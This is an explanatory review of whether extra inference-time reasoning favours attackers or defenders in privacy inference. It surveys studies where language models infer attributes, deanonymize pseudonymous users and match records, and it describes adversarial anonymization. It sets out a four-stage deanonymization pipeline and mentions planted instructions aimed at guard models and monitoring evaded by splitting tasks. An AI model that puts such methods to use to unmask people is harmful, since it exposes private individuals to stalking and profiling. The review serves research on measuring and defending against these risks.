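# Does more inference-time reasoning favor attackers or defenders in privacy inference?

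## Privacy inference, reasoning budgets and the offense-defense balance

Privacy inference means deducing a personal fact or a person's identity from material that does not state it. Language models do this well and cheaply. They can also help prevent it, by rewriting a text before its author posts it or by deciding what a digital assistant may disclose about its user. Newer models can use extra computation to reason before they answer. It is an open question whether that reasoning helps people who extract sensitive facts more than it helps people who hide them.

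*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. A pseudonymous Reddit commenter complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, on the grounds that drivers there in particular use the hook turn. The hook turn is a clue, meaning a detail that narrows down a person or place without naming it. The attacker is whoever uses a model to make such an inference, whether a stalker, an advertiser, a police force or a researcher measuring the risk.

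Attribute inference means inferring traits such as location, age, income or occupation from a person's text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack formally. The attacker inserts a user's text into a prompt that asks for a list of attributes, and the model returns a value for each. The attacker chooses the model and prompt to get as many values right as possible. Staab and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 520 Reddit profiles that they had labeled by hand with eight attributes. The models reached up to 85% accuracy with one guess and 95% with three, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelers.

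Deanonymization goes further by linking a pseudonymous profile or record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe it as profiling the anonymous author and then matching the profile to a known identity. They removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, then gave what remained to a model with web search. The model identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

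Researchers usually score deanonymization from counts like those, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, here 90%. Recall is the share of findable targets that the attacker correctly identifies, here 67%. Recall at a given precision is the share of findable targets an attacker can identify while limiting guesses enough to keep precision at that level. The 67% figure probably overstates the attack's strength, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not guarding their anonymity very hard.

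Privacy inference differs from the older problem of memorization, in which a model recites text from its training data, because it can expose information about someone from a comment written this morning. Inference also draws on stored knowledge, but that knowledge need not be about the commenter. GPT-4 had to know what a hook turn is, for example, which is knowledge about traffic. Staab and colleagues checked the Reddit profiles in their study for memorized text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out memorization, since they suspect that most training sets include Hacker News and Reddit. They argue that it cannot be the whole explanation because their attack improved when the model reasoned more. This is fair but partial evidence, since longer reasoning might also help a model retrieve something it had memorized.

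### Inference-time reasoning and how experiments ration it

Inference-time reasoning, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to work through a problem before it answers. To reason more, the model writes a longer intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, while its weights stay the same. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning allowed, set either in tokens (word fragments) or as an effort level such as low, medium or high.

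The most familiar form of extra reasoning is a single, longer chain of thought, in which each step builds on the previous ones. Given the hook-turn comment, a model might list the places where drivers make hook turns, check whether the rest of the comment fits, and settle on a city. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a model that starts from a misconception then has to correct itself within that same chain.

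A model can make many independent attempts at a problem, instead of one long one, and choose the most frequent answer. If nine of sixteen attempts to work out where a photograph was taken give Lisbon, the attacker chooses Lisbon. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used voting over as many as 64 answers per problem, but the results did not match those of a version of the same model that they had trained to reason at length. They interpret this as evidence that long chains of reasoning work better than voting, although only one of the two models had the extra training.

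Voting seems to suit attackers better than defenders who rewrite text, because guesses such as city names are easy to count, while two rewrites of a paragraph almost never match word for word. A defender who samples twenty rewrites needs a judge to choose among them, and Hariri and colleagues warn that picking the top score from an imperfect judge becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows.

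A model can also use its reasoning budget for search. In the version Hariri and colleagues formalize, the model keeps several unfinished lines of reasoning, extends the promising ones and drops the others. In privacy work, search more often means tool use, in which the model queries the web, reads the results, reasons about them and queries again. A larger budget then gives the model new information as well as more reasoning. Lermen and colleagues concede that, with their web-searching agent, they could not easily separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

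Ten thousand tokens can be used on one reasoning trace, twenty short samples or a series of web queries, and these procedures fail in different ways. Hariri and colleagues therefore object to treating the "budget" as a single number. They want researchers to evaluate the whole inference system, including the prompt, sampling, selection rule and stopping rule.

Experimenters usually vary reasoning in commercial models through an effort setting, whose levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, depending on the model, and its models also use fewer tokens on easy tasks within a level. A response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI hides from the customer but bills as output. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".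 Lower effort also means fewer tool calls on Anthropic's Claude models, so changing the setting for a web-searching attacker changes how much it looks up as well as how long it reasons.

A cruder method is to switch reasoning on or off. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a test in which four models did the same 1,000 tasks twice, with only the reasoning setting changed. A no-reasoning baseline is becoming harder to get, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning and Anthropic no longer lets users turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5.

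Researchers who run open models themselves can control how long a model reasons with budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning stage once the trace hits a token limit, so the model has to answer. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker when the model tries to stop and add the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish, but after the added "Wait" it rechecks the word and finds three. On a set of 30 competition math problems, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains flattened out after about six forced continuations, and too many can trap the model in a loop.

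Wu (2025) tested the two halves of the method separately in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of a bigger budget came from cutting reasoning short, since small budgets force premature answers and accuracy rises as that limit is relaxed. Adding "Wait" mostly made models repeat themselves, and sometimes made them switch between a right answer and a wrong one. The *s1* model improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth.

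*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) used budget forcing on models that hold personal data, with budgets of 0, 175, 350, 700 and 1,050 tokens. Without budget forcing, the models reasoned for about 350 tokens on average. The two lowest budgets therefore show the effect of cutting a typical trace short, and the two highest show the effect of repeatedly nudging a model to reconsider. Neither is quite the same as testing a model that has learned to reason longer when a problem requires it.

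### Reasoning budget is not model strength

A stronger model and a larger reasoning budget can both raise an attacker's success, and published comparisons often change both at once. Changing the model can matter more than moving from the lowest effort setting to the highest. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often beats its predecessors at their second-highest setting. Effort labels also aren't comparable across models, since Anthropic says the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

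When a newer reasoning model locates a photograph that an older model without reasoning could not, the cause may be the reasoning, more street scenes in the training data, better reading of shop signs, or fewer refusals. Only running the same model at several reasoning budgets isolates the effect of reasoning. *Not Where You Think* (2026), on hiding the location of photographs, correctly notes that model capability affects both attackers and defenders, but this is a separate claim from one about reasoning budgets.

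### Where a defender can stand

The earliest defense is to use an anonymizer, a model that rewrites a text or edits an image before release so that others can infer less from it. Yan and colleagues note that the user controls only the text and can't change the attacker's prompt or model. Staab and colleagues ran their profiles through state-of-the-art anonymization tools and found that models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, from regional slang and context. A better anonymizer has to find clues such as a mention of a hook turn and replace them with something less specific, such as a long red light. The method in *Not Where You Think* goes further by editing small clues in a photograph so that they suggest a false location.

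A guard, by contrast, is a model that holds private data and must decide what to disclose and to whom. Green and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that knows a user's medication history, which it should share with a doctor but not with a travel booking site. Their main test uses 20 invented people with 26 data fields each, across eight situations such as booking a restaurant table. In each case the model decides whether to share one field. The attacker may have no text to analyze, and instead asks the guard for the data or plants instructions where the guard will read them.

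The third position is that of the provider, the company that runs the model the attacker is using. It can train the model to refuse invasive requests or monitor customers for signs of misuse. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that most models did not filter such prompts. Yan and colleagues add that providers cannot simply weaken a model's reasoning, because that would also make the model worse for everyone else. Lermen and colleagues doubt that monitoring will work either, because their attack can be split into summarizing, searching and ranking tasks that all look harmless. This is a problem of what security studies calls distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell the means of attack from the means of defense.

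Anonymizers and guards can directly use a larger reasoning budget. A provider could spend reasoning on screening requests, but its main defense is controlling access to the model, which it cannot do once an attacker has downloaded an open model's weights.

### The offense-defense balance

Security scholars have long asked whether a technology makes attacking easier relative to defending. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must invest, relative to a defender, to reach a given level of success. In a common version of the idea, if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes the ratio holds at every scale, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, when the ratio may change as spending grows.

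Their replacement begins with a function. Let $A$ be the attacker's investment, $D$ the defender's, and $F(A,D)$ the success the attacker can expect from that pair. In privacy inference, success might be the chance of naming the right city, or recall at 99% precision. Fix a threshold of success $S^*$. The ratio-for-success is

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

The ratio is the defender's reasoning budget divided by the smallest budget that lets the attacker reach the threshold. A larger ratio means an easier attack. In the 3-to-1 example, the ratio is one third.

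The companion measure, success-from-a-ratio, is the attacker's success at a fixed ratio of spending between the two sides. For a chosen ratio $R^*$, it is $F(D/R^*, D)$. For example, $R^* = 1$ gives the attacker's success when both sides spend the same.

Both measures depend on $D$, so both can change as spending grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the change offensive scaling if the measures rise, which shifts the balance toward the attacker, and defensive scaling if they fall. The direction can reverse as spending grows, as it does in their models of invasions and cyberattacks.

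In an invented example, an anonymizer spends 1,000 reasoning tokens rewriting a post, and an attacker then needs 2,000 for a 50% chance of recovering the author's city. The ratio-for-success is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. The anonymizer then doubles its budget to 2,000 tokens.

| Anonymizer's tokens | Attacker's tokens for 50% success | Ratio-for-success | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | starting point |
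| 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.67 | offensive scaling |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | no change |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.33 | defensive scaling |

In every row after the first, the attacker needs more reasoning than before. Under offensive scaling, the defender's extra reasoning therefore still makes the attack harder, but the attacker can cancel it out with a proportionally smaller increase. More generally, if the attacker's required budget grows as $D^p$, where $D$ is the defender's budget, the ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's scales as $D^{1-p}$. Scaling then favors the attacker when $p$ is below one and the defender when $p$ is above one.

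Reasoning budgets can shift the balance only for text between the formula's two extremes. At one extreme, the rewrite has removed every clue to the city, so the attacker may not reach the threshold with any amount of reasoning, and the ratio is effectively zero. At the other, the text contains a clue as revealing as a hook turn, and the attacker may need hardly any reasoning. GPT-4 solved that case before models with adjustable reasoning budgets existed.

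Tokens are one of several possible units for measuring investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investment to mean resources spent, capabilities fielded or welfare given up, and the choice can change whether more reasoning appears to favor attackers or defenders.

### What an answer would require

More precisely, the question is whether the ratio-for-success rises or falls when the attacker and the defender both get larger reasoning budgets and the defense has to preserve the same utility.

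Utility is how much of the original usefulness or meaning survives the defense. Unless defenses must preserve utility, the question is trivial, because an anonymizer can defeat every attack by deleting all the text, and a guard can do so by sharing nothing. Green and colleagues therefore score a guard both on whether it shares the fields it should and on whether it withholds the rest.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study from a neighboring field, measures how much computation it takes to train a language model until an automated attack succeeds at most 10% of the time, while keeping the model's ordinary accuracy within two points of its starting value. The required computation grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation. Privacy inference research could use the same design, fixing both attack success and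 accuracy, but the exponent does not carry over because the study varied model size and training rather than reasoning, and gave the attack a fixed number of iterations.

Most experiments vary only one side's reasoning budget. Lermen and colleagues raised the attacking model's reasoning effort against profiles they had already redacted. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort on photographs, with a defense that uses an image-generating diffusion model and no matching increase in the defender's reasoning. Green and colleagues varied only the guard's budget.

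The invented example shows why such results cannot settle which side reasoning favors. If the anonymizer stays at 1,000 tokens while the attacker's budget rises, the attacker's success rate reaches 50% at 2,000 tokens. This is the first row of the table, and it is compatible with all three other rows. If the attacker instead stays at 2,000 tokens and the anonymizer's budget doubles, success falls below 50% in all three cases, because the attacker would need 3,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens to return to 50%. The first experiment would seem to show that reasoning helps attackers and the second that it helps defenders, and both findings would be correct for the side tested. Finding out which row is true requires giving the attacker more tokens against the better rewrite and measuring how many it needs to reach 50% again. The experiment therefore needs at least two anonymizer budgets, at equal utility,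 and enough attacker budgets at each to find where success crosses 50%.

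## The case that reasoning favors attackers

In 2023, Staab and colleagues warned about privacy inference mainly because language models reduced the effort it took. A patient person with a search engine could already work out where a Reddit commenter lived. The researchers did this themselves to label their 520 profiles, which took about 112 hours, and found that models worked about 240 times faster.

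They also found that redaction reduced the attacker's accuracy less on traits that took more inference. A commercial tool from Microsoft used asterisks to replace the locations, ages, organizations and dates it detected, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The labelers had rated each trait from 1 to 5 by how hard it was to work out. On the easiest traits, where the author comes close to stating the answer, redaction lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 41 percentage points. At level 3, where the labelers had to reason from context, it lowered accuracy by 14 points. If redaction removes what people state but leaves much of what a reader can infer, it should protect less against a model that infers better.

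Lermen and colleagues extend this argument to reasoning models and to whole identities. They think a skilled investigator would notice the same signals that their models use. But for a few dollars, a model can combine many weak clues, check a candidate against all of them, and make no guess if the clues don't fit. Pseudonymous users have been relatively safe because investigating most of them was too expensive.

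### Naming people from their posts

The web-searching agent identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at 90% precision and $1 to $4 per profile, starting from a summary of each user's posts. Lermen et al. had removed the users' own names, handles and personal web addresses from the summaries but kept institutions, hobbies and the names of colleagues. A careful pseudonymous user might never mention these details.

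Their smaller tests give some idea of how much this matters. Among 25 academics on Reddit, the agent identified 13 and named the wrong person five times. Among 36 people who had asked for résumé advice on a forum for software engineers, it identified nine and named the wrong person once. The researchers attributed the lower rate to the posts, many of which discussed generic engineering topics.

They also tried the agent on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted to protect the scientists' identities before publishing. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers had no answer key, but they judged nine of the names to be right and two to conflict with the transcript. Nine of 33 is 27%, compared with 67% of the Hacker News users. The attack does work on people who never linked their own accounts,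 but the 67% figure is a poor guide to how often it succeeds on them.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Because the agent relied on an opaque search engine, Lermen and colleagues built another attack with four separate stages that they could switch on and off.

1. **Extract.** A model reads a user's posts and summarizes whatever might help identify the person, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
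2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and retrieves the candidates nearest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate. A stronger model can then compare that candidate with the target in more detail.
4. **Calibrate.** The attack scores its confidence in each match, so that the attacker can keep the best matches and discard the rest.

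The paper illustrates the reasoning stage with an invented film, *Neon Horizon*. The target loved the actor Timothee in a rooftop fight. Three candidates have reviewed the film. One mentions only the visuals, another thinks Timothee ruined it, and the last praises both him and the rooftop scene. The model picks the last candidate, and a closer check finds that this candidate and the target both mention the neon lighting too. Few people will single out the same actor, scene and lighting, even if many like the same actor.

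The researchers needed pairs of profiles that they knew belonged to the same person. For one dataset, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, and tested whether the attack could find each owner among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For another, they split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into posts from the largest film forum and posts from five smaller ones. The attack used only film reviews, and 48% of the users had just one film in common between their two halves. For the last dataset, they split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, separated by a year, and added 5,000 other people's profiles as decoys.

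Splitting accounts avoids relying on people who publicly identify themselves, but the researchers acknowledge that two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than someone's public and secret accounts do.

### What a larger reasoning budget adds

Lermen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at both low and high reasoning effort on two of these datasets. This is their most direct evidence on reasoning budgets because the model stayed the same.

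| Test | Precision | Recall, low effort | Recall, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 90% | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 98% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 99% | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 90% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Reddit film forums | 98% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Reddit film forums | 99% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

On Hacker News, high reasoning effort made no difference for an attacker who could accept one wrong name in ten, but it exposed about 90 more people out of 987 for an attacker who could accept only one in a hundred. The test's design probably explains the difference. A cheaper model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, had already chosen one candidate from a shortlist of 100, and GPT-5.2 only judged whether that candidate was right. Extra effort could therefore help GPT-5.2 separate good matches from bad ones more reliably, but not find new candidates.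 That reliability matters most when the attacker can accept very few mistakes.

On the film forums, high reasoning effort improved recall at every level of precision. At the strictest level, 99%, it roughly doubled recall, but only from about 140 to about 270 of 9,781 people. Reasoning seems to matter more when the clues are sparse. How much people wrote made a far bigger difference than reasoning effort. At 90% precision and high effort, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between the two halves of their data and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

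The paper also reports a much larger gain on Hacker News, where adding a reasoning stage to an attack that had just picked the nearest embedding raised recall at 99% precision from 4.4% to 45.1%. The new stage brought in two more models and let the attack choose among 100 candidates. At low effort, the stage adds 31.6 points, and moving to high effort adds the other 9.1.

The reasoning stage also reduced how much recall the attack lost as the candidate pool grew. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% with reasoning, and from 48% to 27% with embeddings alone. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% recall among a million candidates, though they had no pool that large to test.

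Attackers can also use computation to compare matches with each other. On the profiles split by time, Lermen and colleagues ran a tournament in which the smaller GPT-5-mini repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible. Over 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, this raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%. Only someone attacking many people at once can use this method, because it ranks targets against one another. It also failed on the film forums, where its ranking gave 0.7% recall, compared with 3.1% from GPT-5.2's own confidence scores, so the extra computation did not make up for using a weaker model.

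### Effort also buys more searching

Models with web search also identified more people when they were given more reasoning. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews about work, each based on web pages about a real person who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They removed direct identifiers, then told models to name the interviewee, allowing up to ten web searches. GPT-5 Mini named the right person in 24.8% of interviews at minimal reasoning effort and 38.7% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, did so in 38.9% with no reasoning and 48.1% at its extra-high setting.

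These gains are larger than most of those in the table above, but they combine the effects of reasoning and searching. At high effort, GPT-5 Mini did between six and seven rounds of searching and reading instead of two, and processed about 17 times as much input. The share of interviews for which the right name appeared in its search results rose by 16.5 percentage points, while its accuracy rose by 13.9 points. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the increases were 11.3 and 9.2 points. The models apparently improved by finding the right name more often, since accuracy rose less than that share did.

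Deciding what to search for is also part of reasoning. GPT-5 Mini almost never searched for the interviewee by name at minimal effort, but it did so in about a third of interviews at high effort, which suggests that it was forming a guess and then testing it. The attacker benefits whether the gain comes from thinking or searching, but the distinction matters when comparing attackers with defenders, because an anonymizer that only rewrites text gets no new information from reasoning longer.

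Wen and Li's results also show how easily model strength can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra with no reasoning matched GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort, and took 13 seconds per interview instead of 127.

Their study also makes the memorization objection harder to dismiss. With web search off, three open-weight models still named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees. With search on, one of them, Kimi K3, often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any result. When the researchers reran those interviews without search, Kimi K3 again got 81% of them right, compared with only 25% of the interviews where the name had first appeared in its search results.

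For some models, roughly half of the successes come from already knowing about the person. People who invite questions from strangers on Reddit are more likely than most to appear in training data, so the share should be lower for private individuals. Identification from memorized knowledge still exposes the person, but none of these studies tested how much of the benefit of extra effort comes from recalling names.

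### Why abstaining matters

An attacker searching for a thousand pseudonymous users will often be looking for people who are not among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi (r + m) + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of targets who have a true match in the pool, and $r$ is recall. The false match rate, $m$, is the share of targets with a true match whom the attack matches to the wrong person, and $f$ is the share of targets *without* a true match for whom the attack names someone.

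Suppose an attack correctly identifies 40% of the targets who have a match, names the wrong person for 2% of them, and names the wrong person for 0.1% of the targets who have no match. If every target has a match, precision is 95%. Now suppose only 100 of 100,000 targets have a match. The attack correctly identifies 40 of them and names the wrong person for two, but it also names the wrong person for about 100 of the other 99,900. Precision falls to 28%, so most of the people it names are wrong matches.

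The attacker could try to fix this by finding more people or by guessing less often on targets who can't be found. The table compares doubling recall with cutting false guesses on those targets to a tenth, keeping the other illustrative rates the same.

| Targets with a match | Precision at the starting rates | With recall doubled to 80% | With false guesses cut to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 98% | 95% |
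| 1 in 100 | 77% | 87% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 44% | 77% |

When matches are rare, avoiding false matches matters more than finding additional true ones. The case for attackers therefore relies heavily on results at 99% precision, where high reasoning effort helped most. If longer reasoning mainly helps a model recognize when not to guess, it makes mass deanonymization practical in a way that a few extra points of recall would not.

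Wen and Li found some support for this in the confidence labels that models attached to their answers. Among the names that GPT-5 Mini marked as high confidence or better, precision rose from 44% at minimal effort to 69% at high effort, and the share of interviews with such a name rose from 11% to 30%. About 94% of the names that GPT-5.6 Terra marked this way were correct. More effort did not change that figure, but it increased the share of interviews with such a name from 29% to 36%.

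This evidence is incomplete, however, because every target had a match in the pool in both of the tests where Lermen and colleagues varied effort. The tests therefore measured how well high effort avoids picking the wrong candidate when the right one is present, but not how often it produces false guesses for people who have no match. Those false guesses dominate the calculation when matches are rare.

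The researchers did test unfindable targets separately, without varying reasoning effort, by adding 5,000 of them to the Reddit profiles split by time. They report that the attack still found about 9% of findable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. By their own formula, that precision would allow only about one false guess per million unfindable targets, and 5,000 are too few to establish a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 10,000, which this test could easily miss, precision would be about 8%.

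### Weak clues in other kinds of data

Combining clues used to require a specialist. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published a purpose-built algorithm that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general-purpose model could do similar work from plain instructions. They gave it the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and a few ratings from one of those users, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find which user the ratings came from.

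With eight ratings to go on, the old algorithm identified over 98% of users and GPT-5 identified 99%. With only two, the algorithm identified 56% to 60%, GPT-5 79%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53%, though Claude's results varied widely between runs. The researchers inspected the failures and found that Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 made better use of small differences in dates and ratings. This fits the argument that reasoning helps attackers. But the comparison is between two different models at unspecified reasoning budgets, so it can't show that more reasoning would have improved Claude 4.5's results.

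Ko and colleagues also tested messier data, including 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006. They chose people who kept searching for the same places, jobs or niche interests, and excluded anyone who had searched for their own name. A Gemini agent with web search made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. A similar agent identified one person from 30 anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Because the researchers selected both sets for being revealing, neither result is an estimate of the success rate on ordinary users.

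In a more controlled test, the researchers built pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. When they asked only for a routine business analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 77% of cases on average and GPT-5 in 13%. When they asked directly for the person in both tables, the rates were 92% and 85%. Claude 4.5 was therefore much more likely to make links nobody had requested, although it was worse than GPT-5 at matching sparse Netflix ratings. An attack's success rate thus reflects a model's default behavior and refusals as well as its ability to reason.

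Writing style is another source of weak clues. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to identify who wrote news articles using GPT-4.1, which does not write a reasoning trace before answering. Their agent measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary, and gave the model these measurements along with the comparison it had to make. They scored the agent by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

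In the easier version of the task, the agent had to decide whether a suspect had written an article, and half of the articles were the suspect's. With 500 samples of the suspect's writing, it reached an F1 of 0.83. Without the measurements, the same model reached 0.68. With ten suspects instead of one, the full method's F1 fell to 0.36. In the harder version, the agent had to find the author without a list of suspects. It ranked the right person first only 7.8% of the time, even with a database of authors that the researchers had prepared in advance. With web search alone, the agent's list of 20 candidates included the true author for 1.2% of articles, and the full attack never succeeded.

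This is a useful check on the attackers' case, although it doesn't test the effect of reasoning budgets. Reasoning cannot help a model identify someone who isn't on the list. Wen and Li found the same bottleneck. Once the right person appeared in the search results, models named them 91% of the time, but no model got the right person into its results for more than about 53% of interviews.

### The falling price of an investigation

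The economic argument rests on a much weaker claim about reasoning than the technical one does. It requires only that an attack be good enough and cost far less than hiring a human investigator. Lermen and colleagues say their agent takes minutes per target on work that would take a person hours. All of their agent experiments cost less than $2,000 in total.

According to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a more recent study by researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR found that an agent could match a professional private investigator's results for $16, compared with nearly $300 for the investigator. The researchers then had the agent compile dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, at about $100 per dossier. Of the 89 people who read theirs in full, 80% found at least one thing that shocked them, and they rated the dossiers' accuracy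 at 8.2 out of 10 on average. In one case, the agent pieced together the dates of a volunteer's past and present relationships, found that they overlapped, and exposed an affair he thought he had hidden well.

Attackers can also choose where to use more reasoning. In the Hacker News attack, the cheap model sorted through 100 candidates and the expensive one examined a single pair, so raising the effort setting affected only a small part of the work. A stalker with one target can pay for the highest setting throughout, while someone unmasking thousands of accounts can reserve it for promising matches.

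Lermen and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry between the costs of attack and defense may force people to reconsider what can stay private online. Their experiments support half of that claim, because they measured the cost of the attack but not of a defense. Lower prices are also not the same as larger reasoning budgets. A $16 investigation shows that attackers have improved on human investigators, but the same models may have made anonymizing text cheap as well, and defenders may have gained just as much.

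### When the target fights back

Most of these attacks targeted text that nobody had rewritten to resist them. Wen and Li tested several defenses on 143 interviews that at least one model had previously cracked. Masking names and other standard identifiers lowered average accuracy across 12 model configurations from 75% to 62%, and replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.6 Terra were both more accurate at the higher effort setting than at the lower one under every defense that altered the text. This is probably the strongest single result for the case that reasoning favors attackers, because extra effort still helped after the defender edited the text. But the defender had no chance to change the edits in response to the attacker's extra effort.

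A defender who knows how an attack works can counter it more effectively. Zhang and Zhang had their agent explain which features identified an author, then told a model to rewrite the article with those features in mind. The agent's F1 against a single suspect fell from 0.83 to 0.56, close to guessing, whereas an ordinary paraphrase reduced it only to 0.76.

Li and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built this kind of feedback into an anonymizer. Their system masks risky passages, fills them in again, and chooses among the resulting versions based on how well each resists an attack and how much useful content it keeps. They tested it on interviews with real people against three web-searching attackers. Among methods without a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy, every attacker made the fewest identifications against theirs.

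## The case that reasoning favors defenders who rewrite text before release

The case for defenders starts from the fact that they can run the attack first. If extra reasoning helps a model find a subtle clue in a post, the writer can use that model to find and remove the clue before publishing. Li and Li's anonymizer applies the same idea, choosing a rewrite partly by attacking each version itself.

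The author also knows which of a model's guesses are right. An attacker has to decide which guess to believe and when to give up, and much of the gain from high reasoning effort in Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News test came from better judgment about this. An author who lives in Leeds can see that a draft gives too much away even if the model lists Leeds only as its third guess, with little confidence.

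Deleting a clue also limits what any later reasoning can achieve. Let $Y$ be the author's city, $X'$ the published text, $K$ whatever else the attacker knows, and $G$ the attacker's guess after any amount of reasoning. A basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(Y; G) \le I(Y; X', K)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. More reasoning can bring the left side closer to the right side, but only the author's rewrite or the attacker's outside knowledge can change the right side. If two cities fit a rewritten post equally well, an attacker who reasons about it for a week still has to toss a coin. Searching the web is different, because it adds to $K$.

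The author also has some disadvantages. The author has to find every clue to every trait worth hiding, while the attacker needs only enough clues to infer one trait. The author can't see what is in $K$. The author also has only one chance to rewrite the post, before release, because an attacker can save it and analyze it again later with a better model.

### Adversarial anonymization, step by step

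In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called adversarial anonymization. They had GPT-4 play both the attacker and the anonymizer. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the steps formally:

1. The attacker reads the current text and guesses the traits that the author wants to hide, such as location or occupation.
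2. It explains which details led to each guess and rates its confidence.
3. The anonymizer takes the guesses and explanations and rewrites the parts responsible, changing as little else as possible.
4. The attacker reads the new version. The process stops when it can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Kim and colleagues also use a judge that compares each version with the original. Their instructions allow the anonymizer to generalize but not to invent things, so "my husband and I" may become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I".

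Suppose a nurse in Halifax, Nova Scotia, has drafted a short post. This invented example takes it through two rounds.

| Version | Text | What the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Last night shift on the ward done! Grabbed a double-double, caught the first ferry home and slept right through the noon gun. | Halifax, high confidence, because the city fires a gun at noon and has a commuter ferry. Nurse, because of the night shifts on a ward. |
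| After round 1 | Last night shift done! Grabbed a double-double, caught the first ferry home and slept past noon. | Halifax or Vancouver, medium confidence, because a "double-double" is a Canadian coffee order and both cities have commuter ferries. No firm guess about the job. |
| After round 2 | Last night shift done! Grabbed a coffee, headed home and slept past noon. | No guess about the city. Someone who works shifts. |

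The coffee order was in the draft from the start, but the attacker didn't need it while the mention of the noon gun still revealed the city. A second round helps because weaker clues become apparent only after the stronger ones are removed. The final post still expresses relief at finishing a run of night shifts, but it no longer contains any local details.

A defender can use more computation by running more rounds, which is different from letting the model reason for longer within a round.

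### Four attempts to improve the procedure

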